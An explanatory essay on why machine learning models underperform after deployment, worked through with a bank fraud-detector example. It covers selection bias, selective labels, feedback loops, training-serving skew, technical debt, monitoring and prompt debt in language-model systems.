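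Drawing on research on operators in places like power stations and paper mills, Axelsson also argued that most people lose faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms are false. Fraud teams evidently tolerate more false alarms than that, since BBVA's existing system had a precision of about 12% on the same cards. An automatic request for extra verification also takes less work than an investigation.

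It is reasonable to put extra frauds in a test set, because a random sample of 10,000 card payments would contain one or two, far too few to measure recall. But quoting the precision from that test without recalculating it for the live fraud rate is a mistake.

### Choosing the best of many candidates

Hoeffding's bound assumes a single model, fixed before anyone looks at the test results. In practice a team tests many models and keeps the one with the best score, which on average overstates that model's true performance.

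Suppose 20 models each have a true accuracy of 80%, and each is scored on its own 1,000 cases. Chance spreads the scores around 80% with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.26 percentage points. For equally good candidates, *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the winner's average excess as this standard deviation multiplied by the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, which is about 1.87 when N is 20. The winner will therefore score about 82.4% on average. After deployment it will be right 80% of the time, and somebody will probably look for a fault to explain the drop, even though chance in the test scores caused it.

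The excess is smaller when the candidates differ in true quality, because the top score then partly reflects a better model. By the same paper's formula, if true quality accounts for three quarters of the variation in scores, the excess is half what it would be for equally good models with the same noise.

A shared test set also makes the excess smaller. If all 20 models are tested on the same 1,000 cases, and the cases happen to be easy, all the scores rise together. The team then overestimates every model, but no model gains an advantage over the others. Luck can put one model ahead only through the cases on which the models disagree, and similar models disagree less.

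*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on the ImageNet benchmark. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. That corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.6 between their results. If the 20 models in the example were equally correlated, the winner's excess would be multiplied by √(1 − 0.6), which reduces it from 2.4 points to about 1.5.

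Repeated testing is riskier when the team adjusts each model after seeing the last score. For k models chosen in advance and tested on n cases, the error in the scores is at most on the order of √(log k / n). Adapting to the results can raise it, in the worst case, to the order of √(k / n). With 100 models and 10,000 cases, the second quantity is nearly five times the first. In practice, researchers who built new test sets for popular benchmarks found little overfitting of this kind after years of heavy reuse, a result that Mania and colleagues set out to explain.

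A company that rents a language model faces the same problem when it picks the top model from a public leaderboard. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the excess by repeatedly redrawing the benchmark's tasks, ranking the models again, and measuring how far each new winner's score exceeded that model's original score. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, two of 173 models tied for first at 79.2%, and the estimated excess was 0.9 points. If all 173 models had been equally good and their errors independent, the formula above would give about 5 points, so real differences between the models and the use of the same tasks for all of them evidently remove most of the effect.

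The remaining excess in a score can still determine which model ranks first. Xu and colleagues found that the top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the leader's estimated excess ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

If there is enough data, the remedy is to choose the best model on one set of cases and score it once on another, as the BBVA team did with its threshold.

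### Blocked payments and missing labels

In the cases so far, the live data differed from the test data for reasons outside the model. A deployed model can also change the data, starting with the labels.

The missing outcomes of blocked payments are an example of selective labels, a term that *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) credits to a 2017 paper on bail by Lakkaraju and colleagues. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can observe whether that person would have failed to appear for trial, one of the outcomes a risk score is supposed to predict.

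Suppose the bank's model blocks 10,000 of a million payments, and 2,000 of the approved ones turn out to be fraud. Anywhere from 0 to 10,000 of the blocked payments could be fraud. So the model's precision could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and its recall anywhere from 0% to 83% (10,000 out of 12,000). More payments of the same kind would not narrow these ranges.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives conditions under which the data determine a model's performance. Roughly, among cases with the same recorded features, which ones get labeled must be unrelated to the outcome, and every kind of case must have some chance of being labeled. A judge who notices things that aren't in the file can break the first condition. An automatic threshold breaks the second, because payments above it are blocked and so never get a label.

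That is the statistical reason for approving a small random share of payments, a practice Tax and colleagues describe. If the bank lets through 100 of the 10,000 payments it would have blocked, and 60 turn out to be fraudulent, it can estimate precision at 60% and recall at 75%. By Hoeffding's bound, precision is then between about 46% and 74%, and recall between about 70% and 79%. Without the sample, the bank would know almost nothing about either figure, but collecting it means letting 60 frauds through.

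Without such a sample, some teams treat every blocked case as a confirmed fraud and train the next model on it. In *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) simulated this with more than 500,000 real applications to open accounts at a large bank. About 1% were fraudulent, and the team set each model's threshold so that it would appear to flag 5% of honest applicants. Each round added the previous model's false alarms to the data as frauds. The next model learned to flag similar people, and the faulty labels made those flags look correct.

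The measured false-alarm rate therefore stayed at 5% while the true rate rose, so a bank in this position would see nothing wrong in its own figures. In the older of two age groups, the model flagged 8% of honest applicants in the first round and 30% by the fourth and last.

### Fraudsters and borrowers who respond

People also change their behaviour in response to a model. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a hypothetical lender who finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans more often than applicants in sneakers, and starts lending on that basis. Soon everyone applies in Oxfords, without becoming any more likely to repay. The pattern held in the stored data, so an offline test would have confirmed it.

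Pombal and colleagues also simulated a version of this. They added two artificial features that helped to reveal fraud in the training data, then made them useless in the test period, as if fraudsters had adapted. The models had relied so heavily on these features that they missed other useful patterns in the data. The models that scored best before the change were not the best afterwards, so the bank would have picked the wrong one.

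Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave a formal account of models that influence what they predict. Write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results when an organisation acts on that model. What matters after deployment is the model's average loss on the data it produces itself, which they call the performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[loss of θ on a case drawn from D(θ)]

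An offline test of a new model uses data gathered under the old one, so it measures the loss of θ_new on D(θ_old), the data distribution under the old model. The loss after deployment is the loss of θ_new on D(θ_new), which is a different quantity however large the test set is.

The usual response to a drop in performance is to retrain on recent data. Each round fits the best model for the distribution that the last model produced. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process converges if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point) and the data distribution changes only slightly when the model does. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. When it converges, the model is "performatively stable", meaning another round of retraining would return the same model.

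Their example of a biased coin also applies to loans. Suppose that on neutral terms 70% of one group of borrowers would default and 30% of another. (These rates are unusually high, but they keep the arithmetic simple.) The bank charges more to people it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose each percentage point that the forecast is above or below 50% raises or lowers the actual default rate by 0.2 points. The first model forecasts 70% for the riskier group, and when the bank sets its terms accordingly, 74% default. The retrained model forecasts 74%, and 74.8% default. With further retraining, the forecast and the actual rate both settle at 75%.

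The stable model doesn't have the lowest error. Squared error is lowest if the bank forecasts 83% for the riskier group, of whom about 77% then default. That forecast is too high, but it would improve the bank's score partly by pushing people into default, which makes the outcomes more lopsided and so easier to predict. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), a follow-up paper, gives examples where retraining settles on the model with the highest performative risk, so a model that no longer needs retraining may still be a bad one.

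With fraud, the feedback usually runs the other way, since criminals abandon a method once the model catches it. The theory fits this less well because it assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution, whenever the organisation deploys it. That assumption fails if a gang keeps learning from each blocked payment, or moves on because another bank has improved its defences.

### Many parts that all have to work

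A test score also leaves out the rest of the system. If a payment depends on 20 independent parts, such as data feeds, feature stores and the model server, and each works 99.5% of the time, all 20 work at once only about 90% of the time (0.995²⁰). At a million payments a day, around 95,000 would be affected by at least one failure. For the whole chain to work 99.5% of the time, each part could fail only about once in 4,000 payments.

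Real failures are not independent, but this can lower the system's success rate only slightly. If no two parts ever failed on the same payment, the system would work 90.0% of the time instead of 90.5%. If the parts always failed together, for example because they all rely on one database, it would work 99.5% of the time. Shared causes of failure therefore raise the success rate, although each outage then stops every part at once.

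The calculation assumes that every part is essential and gets only one try. If each part can retry once, and the two attempts fail independently, the chance that a part fails drops from 1 in 200 to 1 in 40,000, and the whole system works 99.95% of the time. Retries don't help when a part returns a wrong answer without reporting an error.

### The sizes that theory leaves open

Each of these results depends on a given fraud rate, similarity between candidates or response by fraudsters. Theory cannot establish how large the effects are in practice, because those conditions have to be measured.

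Theorists can bound a model's live error by its test error plus a measure of how far the distribution of live data differs from that of the test data, as *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) does. But a team cannot compute that difference before it has live data, and measuring concept shift, a change in the relationship between inputs and labels, also requires live labels, which arrive late or never. The bound also gives only a maximum for the error, and two models with the same test score can react very differently to the same shift, a problem known as underspecification.

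A model's accuracy may rise or fall after deployment. The model that was right on 98% of domestic payments and 80% of foreign ones scored 97.1% in testing, but it would score 98% in a region where all payments are domestic.

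## Engineers' case that the code around the model is the hard part

Theory assumes that live data may differ from test data. In the experience of engineers who keep models running, many of the differences start in the company's own software. The best-known statement of this view is *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google. The paper argued that developing and launching a machine learning system is fairly quick and cheap, but maintaining it for years is difficult and expensive.

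They borrowed the idea of technical debt from the programmer Ward Cunningham, who introduced it in 1992. Like financial debt, technical debt is sometimes worth taking on. But they argued that machine learning systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code plus some of their own, and that these extra problems are in the connections between parts, so reviewing any single file won't reveal them.

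This is an argument from experience. The paper has no measurements of cost and no count of failures, and Sculley and colleagues admit that technical debt has no strict metric that a team can track. They offer a list of mechanisms drawn from very large systems at one company. Most of these mechanisms are easy to reproduce with the bank's fraud detector.

### How one change spreads

A model weighs its features against one another, so nobody can change one in isolation. Sculley and colleagues call this entanglement, or "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose the detector uses both the country of a purchase and its distance from the customer's home. The two features overlap, and training happened to put most of the weight on distance. An engineer then fills in the distance for online purchases, where it used to be blank. Retraining shifts the weights on both features, so scores also change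 for purchases in shops, whose data the engineer never touched.

The threshold may now be wrong as well, because somebody set it by hand for the old scores. If the old model scored one payment in 1,000 above the threshold and the new one scores one in 500 above it, a bank that handles a million payments a day will stop 2,000 of them instead of 1,000.

One defence is to train several separate models and combine their answers, but that creates its own entanglement. If three models vote and each is wrong on a different 10% of payments, the majority is never wrong. If the team then improves two of the models so that each is wrong on only 8%, but the same 8%, the majority is wrong on 8% of payments.

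A correction cascade starts when a team needs a model for a slightly different problem and builds it on top of the old one. Suppose the bank launches a business card, and the detector gives honest business trips a score of 0.7 when 0.2 would be right. As a quick fix, a team adds a small second model that subtracts 0.5 from the first model's score for business travel. A year later the first team retrains with business cards included, and its model now gives those trips 0.2 on its own. The second model still subtracts 0.5, so a stolen business card that should score 0.9 gets 0.4 and goes through. Improving the base model has made the system worse, which gives everyone a reason to leave the base model alone. Sculley and colleagues recommend training the original model to tell the cases apart, or accepting the expense of a separate one.

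Undeclared consumers are systems that use a model's output without the knowledge of the model's owners. For example, the marketing team finds a log of the detector's scores and stops offering higher credit limits to customers whose average score is above 0.3. When the fraud team retrains the detector, all scores rise a little, but the ranking of payments stays the same and fraud detection is as good as before. More customers now exceed 0.3, so marketing's offers drop by a third, and its analysts look for the fault in their own campaign. The marketing rule may also change how customers spend, which would alter the detector's data. Restricting access to the scores prevents this, though Sculley and colleagues observe that engineers under deadline pressure will use whatever signal is easiest to get.

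### Data that belongs to someone else

The detector uses a risk rating for each merchant that another team produces. For years that rating has been too low for petrol stations, and the detector has learned to compensate. When the other team corrects the error, the detector still adjusts for it and starts declining genuine petrol purchases. Sculley and colleagues call this an unstable data dependency, and stress that even an improvement to an input can do damage. The bank can freeze a copy of the ratings and move to a new version only after testing it, but the frozen copy goes out of date, and somebody has to maintain both versions.

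Other inputs add little to the model but still leave the system vulnerable when they change. In the paper's example, a company adopts a new product-numbering scheme and, to ease the change, keeps both the old and new numbers as features. New products get only a new number, but old products may have both, and the model still relies on the old numbers for some of them. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, leaving the maintainers with a model that has lost an input it depends on.

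A model ends up with features like this when newer ones make them redundant and nobody notices, when a team adds a whole bundle at once before a deadline, or when someone wants a tiny gain in accuracy. A fraud detector might still count magnetic-stripe payments years after most customers stopped making them. Sculley and colleagues suggest regularly retraining the model with each feature left out in turn to find those that make no difference. This test can mislead when two features are nearly identical. Leaving out either one makes no difference, so both look useless, even though removing both would make the model worse.

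### Code that piles up

Data scientists usually start from a general-purpose package, and the bank's package expects a table of numbers. Payments arrive as messages, so engineers write code to unpack them, fill in blanks and turn the model's score into a decision. Sculley and colleagues thought this "glue code" could make up 95% of a mature system. The main problem comes later, when a better algorithm appears in another package that treats blanks differently. The bank would have to rewrite the glue code to try it, so it keeps what it has. Putting each package behind one common interface makes it easier to swap.

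A pipeline jungle is the same problem in data preparation. Each new feature adds a download, a join or an intermediate file, until nobody can say which steps still matter. Copying a pipeline can also carry over choices that no longer make sense. Zinkevich describes how Google engineers copied the pipeline for a page of fresh, popular posts to use it for a feed. The copy kept dropping older posts, even though they still mattered in the feed.

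Experiments also leave code behind. A team can easily test an idea by adding a branch to the live program that only some payments go through. After ten such experiments, each with its own on-off switch, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and the team has tested only a few. "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" cites the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, as an example of what this can lead to.

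Configuration covers everything engineers set outside the main code, such as which features to use and which dates to train on. The paper lists typical notes: one feature has wrong values from 14 to 17 September, another doesn't exist before 7 October, and a third needs different code before and after 1 November. An analyst at the bank who extends the training period by a month could include four days of bad values without changing the model. Sculley and colleagues want configurations to go through code review, and want engineers to see at a glance how two configurations differ.

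"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" blames much of the glue code and tangled data pipelines on keeping researchers and engineers apart, as Gap did with its clothing-size model. It also warns that time pressure tempts companies to put a prototype straight into production.

### A count that arrives ten minutes late

An ordinary test cannot detect training-serving skew, where the live system computes a feature differently from the training code. For example, a bank's model might use the feature "payments in the past hour". For training, the bank computes it afterwards from complete logs. The live system can't wait for those logs, so it reads the count from a cache, a fast temporary store, that is ten minutes out of date.

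At noon a thief starts testing a stolen card with small payments, one every 30 seconds. At 12:08 the thief buys a television. The training data would record 16 payments in the hour before that purchase, and the model learns from such examples that a burst like this usually means fraud. In live use, the cache is ten minutes behind, so the model receives the count from 11:58, which is zero. The purchase looks normal and goes through. The cache doesn't show all 16 payments until 12:18, after the thief has left the shop.

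The offline test doesn't reveal this, because the counts for the test payments came from the same complete logs. Average values may not reveal it either. A customer who pays twice a day almost always has a count of zero in both versions, so the versions differ mainly on bursts of payments, which the feature is meant to catch.

Zinkevich recommends using the same code for training and live use wherever possible. That prevents many kinds of skew but not this one, since the same counting code returns a different count when it reads older data. His preferred remedy, which does work here, is to save the features exactly as the live system used them and train on those. The model then learns from late counts and gives them less weight, and its test score is lower and more accurate. It still can't detect the burst in time unless the bank pays for a faster cache.

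*The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) points out that a new feature has no live values from before engineers began saving it, so they fill in the past from other stored data, probably with separate code, and risk skew again.

The best example of the problem's size comes from the Google Play app store. *TFX* (Baylor, Breck and colleagues, 2017) describes Google's platform for training and running models, and the store's recommendation system was one of its first users. When the team compared live logs with training data from the same day, they found a few features that were always present in training but always missing from the logs. In an A/B test, removing this skew raised installs from the store's main page by 2%.

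This is stronger evidence than anything in the 2015 paper, because the A/B test isolates one fault and measures its effect on real users. But it is only one case, and the platform's builders chose to publish it and give no margin of error. Zinkevich mentions another 2% gain in Google Play's install rate, apparently from fixing a different fault, which came just from refreshing a table that had not been updated for six months. In a store with over a billion users, each fault prevented many installs while the system appeared to work.

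### Answering in time, at the busiest hour

The proof-of-concept test could run overnight, but Google Play's models handle thousands of requests a second, each within tens of milliseconds, and the team loads new versions several times a day. Baylor and colleagues found that while one model loaded, the slowest request in every thousand took between 500 and 1,500 milliseconds. Giving loading its own small group of processor threads cut that to between 75 and 150 milliseconds. A fraud check that slow would have missed a 100-millisecond limit before the change, and sometimes after it, leaving the payment to the fallback rule.

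Load also varies through the day. A million payments a day is about 12 a second on average. If each check occupies a processor for 50 milliseconds, one processor can handle 20 a second, which sounds like plenty. But payments don't arrive evenly, so some have to queue. In the simplest queueing model the average response time is

response time = processing time / (1 − share of time the processor is busy)

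At 12 payments a second, the processor is busy 60% of the time and the average response takes 125 milliseconds. At 18 a second, it is busy 90% of the time and the average response takes 500 milliseconds. At 25 a second, the queue grows until the rush ends. The bank therefore has to buy enough capacity for the lunch-hour rush before Christmas, and most of it sits idle at night.

The cost of each request hardly matters in a proof of concept. At one cent per request, testing a model on 10,000 payments costs $100. Running the same model on a million payments a day costs $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. At that volume, a slightly less accurate model that costs a hundredth of a cent per request may be the better choice.

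Sometimes the model won't run at all. Baylor and colleagues encountered models that the live servers couldn't use because they had been trained with a newer version of a software library than the servers had.

### Why monitoring is hard

The bank can't monitor the model's accuracy until it knows which payments were fraudulent, and reports of fraud can take weeks. *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Shankar and Parameswaran, 2021) describes late or missing labels as a general problem of live systems, and many of the engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) said that the delay varies unpredictably. The delay also makes recent figures misleading. If 400 of last week's 1,000 alerts were real frauds but customers have so far reported only 100, precision looks like 10% when it is 40%.

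Teams therefore monitor the inputs, usually by testing whether today's payments differ significantly from the training data. With enough data, they nearly always do. Suppose the share of foreign payments rises from 5.0% to 5.1%. With 10,000 payments in each sample, a difference this large would arise by chance about three times in four. With a million in each, it would arise about once in 800, which is rare enough to set off an alarm. But if the model is right on 98% of domestic payments and 80% of foreign ones, its accuracy has fallen by less than 0.02 percentage points. Testing many features adds more false alarms. The BBVA model had 236, and testing each one daily at the usual 5% level would produce about 12 alarms a day even if nothing had changed.

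A team can set a threshold on the size of a change instead. Google Cloud's *The ML.VALIDATE_DATA_SKEW function* documents a check that compares live data with training data. For a feature with categories it uses the L-infinity distance by default, which is the largest change in any one category's share, and it flags a distance above 0.3. Here are two invented changes in how the bank's customers pay:

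| Type of payment | Training data | Live, change A | Live, change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip, in a shop | 60% | 25% | 52% |
| Contactless, in a shop | 25% | 60% | 27% |
| Online | 14% | 14% | 15% |
| Phone order | 1% | 1% | 6% |
| L-infinity distance | | 0.35 | 0.08 |

In change A, shoppers switch from inserting their cards to tapping them. The distance is 0.35, so the check raises an alarm, although the model may be equally accurate on both kinds of payment. In change B, phone orders grow sixfold, but the distance is 0.08 and the check raises no alarm. If the model is right on 60% of phone orders and 98% of everything else, its error rate rises from 2.4% to 4.3%. A lower threshold would catch change B but would also raise alarms for many harmless changes.

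Shankar and Parameswaran propose estimating accuracy without waiting for labels. The team sorts payments into groups, takes the model's accuracy on each group from the stored data, and weights it by the group's share of live traffic. For change B, this gives the right answer of 95.7%. The method assumes the model's accuracy on each group hasn't changed, so the estimate stays the same if thieves find a new trick for phone orders. Finer groups help a little, but some soon contain too few stored payments to calculate an accuracy.

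Baylor and colleagues found that users of Google's platform tended to switch off data checks that raised too many false alarms. No product team asked for the feature that checks a new model before release. Even after the engineers explained it, few turned it on until something broke that it would have caught.

### Checks that engineers recommend

Some useful monitors need no labels. Sculley and colleagues suggest setting limits on a system's actions and alerting someone when it exceeds them. For example, the detector should trigger an alert if it normally blocks one payment in 1,000 and suddenly blocks one in 50. These limits must be loose enough to avoid false alarms, so they catch only large faults. Baylor and colleagues report that most of the bugs they saw were large, but add that they may have missed subtler ones.

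Skew is one of the few faults a team can check for almost exactly, because saved live features should be identical to the training code's values for the same payments. Breck and colleagues recommend attaching an identifier to each sampled payment, so that the bank can count how many features disagree, and on how many payments. The bank also needs the repeatable routine Almeida describes, which can produce training data for any pair of dates. Even a small number of disagreements may have a common cause. For example, if 60 payments out of 10,000 disagree on "payments in the past hour", all 60 might have come within ten minutes of another payment on the same card.

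The team can narrow down the cause of a drop in performance in a similar way. Zinkevich distinguishes three gaps: between training data and held-out data, between held-out data and the next day's data, and between the next day's data and the live system. Some loss in the first two is normal. But a given payment should get exactly the same score in testing and in the live system, so a difference in the third probably means an engineering error.

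Breck and colleagues turned advice of this kind into a scorecard, the ML Test Score. It has 28 tests, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. Among other things, they check whether a simpler model would do as well, whether the team can quickly go back to the previous version, and whether it has tried a new model on a small share of traffic first. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and recording the result, and a full point for automating it. The final score is the lowest of the four totals, so a team with 6 for its model, 5 for data, 4 for infrastructure and 0.5 for monitoring scores 0.5. At that level, Breck and colleagues advise considering "the possibility of serious holes in reliability". A typical proof of concept would score 0, which the scale describes as more of a research project than a production system.

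"The ML Test Score" reports on interviews with 36 teams at Google, based on its checklist of tests for machine learning systems. Even the most common test was in place at no more than 80% of the teams. One team discovered that its input features came from a thousand-line file of code that nobody had tested. Another could not tell if its worldwide service was giving poor predictions in a single country. The paper describes the check for training-serving skew as perhaps the most important test, yet it was among the least common.

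Nobody in that study checked whether teams with higher scores had fewer failures, so the score measures how closely a team follows Google's advice. Because the score is the lowest of the group totals, improving any group but the weakest doesn't change it. Still, if teams at Google were skipping the skew check in 2017, a bank deploying its first model probably would too.

A more expensive remedy is to build the code around the model once and share it across models. Baylor and colleagues say that Google's platform cut the time to get a model into production from months to weeks. It also stores the feature calculations with the trained model, so that training and live use apply the same ones. Such a platform is worth much more to a company with hundreds of models than to one with two.

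### Is this just ordinary software?

Much of the 2015 list, including glue code, abandoned switches and careless configuration, predates machine learning. Knight Capital's loss came from trading software, not a learned model. In the talk *SRE for ML*, Underwood (2021), who founded the team that keeps Google's machine learning systems running, described a machine learning platform as "(Almost) Just another distributed system". It needs capacity planning, monitoring, testing and people on call, like any other.

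Code comments in which programmers admit to shortcuts offer some evidence for this. Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026), in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, used software to find comments such as "TODO: fix this properly" in 477 public code repositories. Such comments made up 4.10% of all comments in machine learning projects, 3.95% in language-model projects and 3.23% in ordinary software. An earlier study had found them twice as common in machine learning projects as in ordinary software, so the difference seems to have shrunk. In both ordinary and language-model projects, developers had removed the first admitted shortcut in a file only 4.2% of the time.

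The counts are rough. Two of the researchers read a sample of 377 flagged comments from the language-model projects and found that 44% were not admissions of debt. More importantly, programmers can only admit to shortcuts they know about, so the petrol-station ratings and the late cache would leave no comment in the code.

Sculley and colleagues had already given a similar reply. Compilers and similar tools can automatically find where one piece of code depends on another, so in many languages a program won't build if someone deletes a function it still uses. But if someone stops filling in a column that a model still uses, everything builds, runs and returns scores. *deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines*, by researchers at Amazon, gives the example of an accidental change in a feature's scale, as when amounts in euros start arriving in cents. Such changes can alter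 a model's predictions, and the researchers call them challenging to detect.

The reply has weakened somewhat since 2015. Google already had an internal tool then for tracing which models used which data, and platforms like TFX now check incoming data against a written description of what each feature should contain. TFX can draft the description from a sample of the data, but the team has to keep it up to date. A simple range check would accept an amount of 4,000 whether it was in euros or cents, because both are plausible.

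The objection seems right about the code but not about the data, because entanglement, silent changes in inputs and late labels have no close equivalent in a payroll program. It also does little to weaken the claim that the trouble lies around the model. Underwood, who finds the work ordinary, makes much the same claim in saying that once models are stable, quality problems often result from systems issues such as stalled pipelines or bad serving settings.

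### What carries over to language models

A bank that rents a language model to draft case notes has no training pipeline, feature weights or retraining schedule to maintain. Entanglement still occurs in the prompt, the written instructions that the harness sends to the model. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (Dingler, 2026) describes wording changes that fix one behaviour and silently break three others. For example, if an investigator asks for shorter notes and an engineer adds "be brief" to the prompt, the notes may stop including the dates of earlier payments.

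Dingler calls the accumulated problem prompt debt and regards it as a form of the debt described in the 2015 paper. Prompts collect instructions whose purpose nobody remembers, much as the fraud detector collected features. They also come to depend on the quirks of a particular version of another company's model. Dingler cites a test in which the March 2023 version of GPT-4 was right 84% of the time on one task and the June version only 51% of the time. Those versions are long out of date, but customers today still have this unstable data dependency, in which the supplier controls the whole model.

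Glue code is at least as common as before, as one would expect when most of the system is code around the model. Selvanayagam and colleagues found code comments such as "HACK: No official tokenizer available for Claude 3", where a developer had to work around something missing from someone else's product. Other comments marked code to remove once an outside library was updated. Of the comments they could assign to a stage of development, 30% concerned deployment and monitoring, more than any other stage.

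In *PromptDebt*, Aljohani and Do (2025) studied programs that call language models. Of 998 sampled comments, 6.6% concerned prompts, 4.5% model settings such as the maximum length of an answer, 4.3% the frameworks that connect programs to models, and 2.1% cost. With a few more about fine-tuning and examples, these categories made up 18%. The other 82% fell outside them, which again suggests that a program built on a language model is mostly ordinary code. The code dates from January 2024 or earlier, before most of today's agents existed, so the proportions may have changed.

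The bank computes no training features, so it has no training-serving skew in the strict sense, but a similar mismatch can arise between the test and live use. In the proof of concept, somebody pasted complete alerts into a chat window. The live harness might cut the payment history to the latest 50 entries to save money, or fetch it from the same late cache. The model then writes a fluent note about an incomplete record. Dingler recommends recording every call with the full text the model received, which would let the bank rerun its test cases on real inputs, as saved features do for the fraud detector.

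He also argues that teams test prompts so little because of the cost. Ordinary software tests cost almost nothing to run, but every prompt test requires paid calls to the model. With 50 test cases, five attempts at each and four calls per attempt, one run takes 1,000 calls, which cost $20 at two cents each. An engineer who adjusts the prompt 30 times in a day would spend $600 testing every version, but could instead just check that two or three outputs look fine.

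## Counts of code, computing and working time

Researchers have since measured some of what Google's engineers described from experience, but the model's share of a system depends on whether they count code, computing or working time. A bank's fraud detector might need only a few hundred lines of code to train its model, but run them on expensive machines every night. Getting the risk department's approval requires no code or computing, but might take months of people's time. A fault that makes a cache report payments ten minutes late might take three weeks to find and one changed line to fix. The model could therefore account for 5% of the lines of code, 30% of the computing and half of the working hours, and none of those figures would measure how hard each part was to get right.

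### Where the 5% came from

"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems", a 2015 paper by Sculley and colleagues, says that a mature system "might end up" with at most 5% machine learning code and at least 95% glue code around a general-purpose package. People often cite it for the broader claim that only 5% of a machine learning system is machine learning code. Sculley and colleagues were arguing that a company might spend less by writing its own learning code than by wrapping somebody else's. The paper doesn't report line counts for any system, and its 5% figure doesn't cover systems built without such packages.

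The idea has probably spread more through the paper's diagram, which shows machine learning code as a small black box surrounded by the rest of the system. The caption gives no data for the box sizes, so the diagram illustrates an opinion.

In any real count, the share of machine learning code would also depend on whether the package was included. Suppose the bank trains its model with a package of 200,000 lines and writes 10,000 lines itself, of which 500 train the model and 9,500 are glue code. Machine learning code is 5% of what the bank wrote, but about 95% of the total with the package included.

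### Computing in Google's pipelines

The largest measurement concerns computing. Xin, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Production Machine Learning Pipelines*, analysed the records of 3,000 pipelines built on Google's TFX platform. Over about four months, these pipelines trained more than 450,000 models for hundreds of teams, in areas such as advertising, maps and video recommendations. TFX logs every step automatically, so the figures don't depend on people's recall.

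Training used a minority of the computing. The paper's introduction puts it at 20% of total computation time, while the detailed breakdown says only "less than a third", which is consistent with 20% but could also mean a much larger share. A later table of costs, for pipelines that don't start each model from an earlier one, implies about 24%.

Analysing and checking data and models used about 35% of the computing, more than training did. Ingestion, which means copying data into the pipeline and dividing it for training and testing, used about 22%. A feature with categories, such as a video's ID, had 10.6 million different values on average, so just ranking the values by frequency took a lot of computing. Some of the computing used for ingestion was due to the design of the TFX platform, which often makes its own copy of the data. It could avoid this if the source provided fixed snapshots.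 The percentages would be different for a company using another platform.

Xin and colleagues included only pipelines that had deployed at least one model, so their study can't show how computing is divided in projects that never went live. Training probably takes a much larger share of the computing in a proof of concept, where a team might try 50 models on one file of data.

The records also end when a pipeline passes its model to the serving system. If answering live requests used as much computing as the whole pipeline, training's share of the combined total would fall from 20% to 10%. So the study supports the claim that training is a small part of the computing needed to keep a model up to date, but it doesn't measure training's share of a whole deployed system's computing.

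The same study found that only one retraining in four led to a release. Every pipeline in the study had already deployed a model, so this figure does not measure how often proofs of concept fail. A new model may go unreleased because it is no better than the current one, it fails a check, or the live system limits how often it accepts updates.

Elsewhere in the paper, about 80% of models are unreleased, which means one in five was released. Pipelines averaged about three unreleased models between releases, which would mean one in four was released. The difference may again come from the denominator. The 80% is a share of all models, so it gives more weight to pipelines that retrain constantly. Most pipelines trained about one model a day, but a few trained close to a thousand.

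Models that were neither released nor used in later training took more than 30% of all computing, even on cautious assumptions. Xin and colleagues found no simple cause. The training code was unchanged from the previous run for 84% of released models and 85% of unreleased ones, and changes in the data didn't distinguish the two groups either. A model that combined many such signals distinguished them better. In a test on stored records, it could have saved half of the wasted computing by stopping runs that wouldn't lead to a release, without holding back any that would.

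### Training compared with serving

These figures date from before most companies used large language models, and they cover predictive models at one very large company. The split between training and serving would vary between companies because serving takes more computing as use grows, while training mostly doesn't.

Suppose the bank spends $100,000 a month on retraining and scores a million payments a day. If serving costs a hundredth of a cent per payment, it comes to $3,000 a month, and retraining is 97% of the combined cost. At one cent per payment, serving comes to $300,000 a month, and retraining's share falls to 25%.

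Developers of large models have started to publish figures on their own computing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the allocation of computing as one of three measurements that the public should be able to follow. But how a developer allocates its computing is a poor guide to how its customers allocate theirs. A bank that rents a language model does no training and pays only to have requests answered. The price presumably covers some of the developer's training costs, but the bank can't see how much.

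### Lines of code in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, has a harness of roughly 512,000 lines of code. *Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code, which centres on a simple loop that calls the model, runs the tools the model selects, and repeats. Most of the code is outside this loop, including a permission system with seven modes and five methods of shortening the text sent to the model, all applied before every call.

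Liu and colleagues repeat an estimate, which they credit to "community analysis", that about 1.6% of the code is "AI decision logic" and the other 98.4% is operational infrastructure. At that rate, the decision logic would be about 8,200 lines. The category has no standard definition, and the share would be higher if it included code that chooses what the model sees, such as the five shortening methods.

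A bigger problem is that the count covers only the harness's code and leaves out the model, whose abilities are in the numbers it learned during training. The 1.6% is a share of the harness, so it isn't evidence that the model is a small part of the system.

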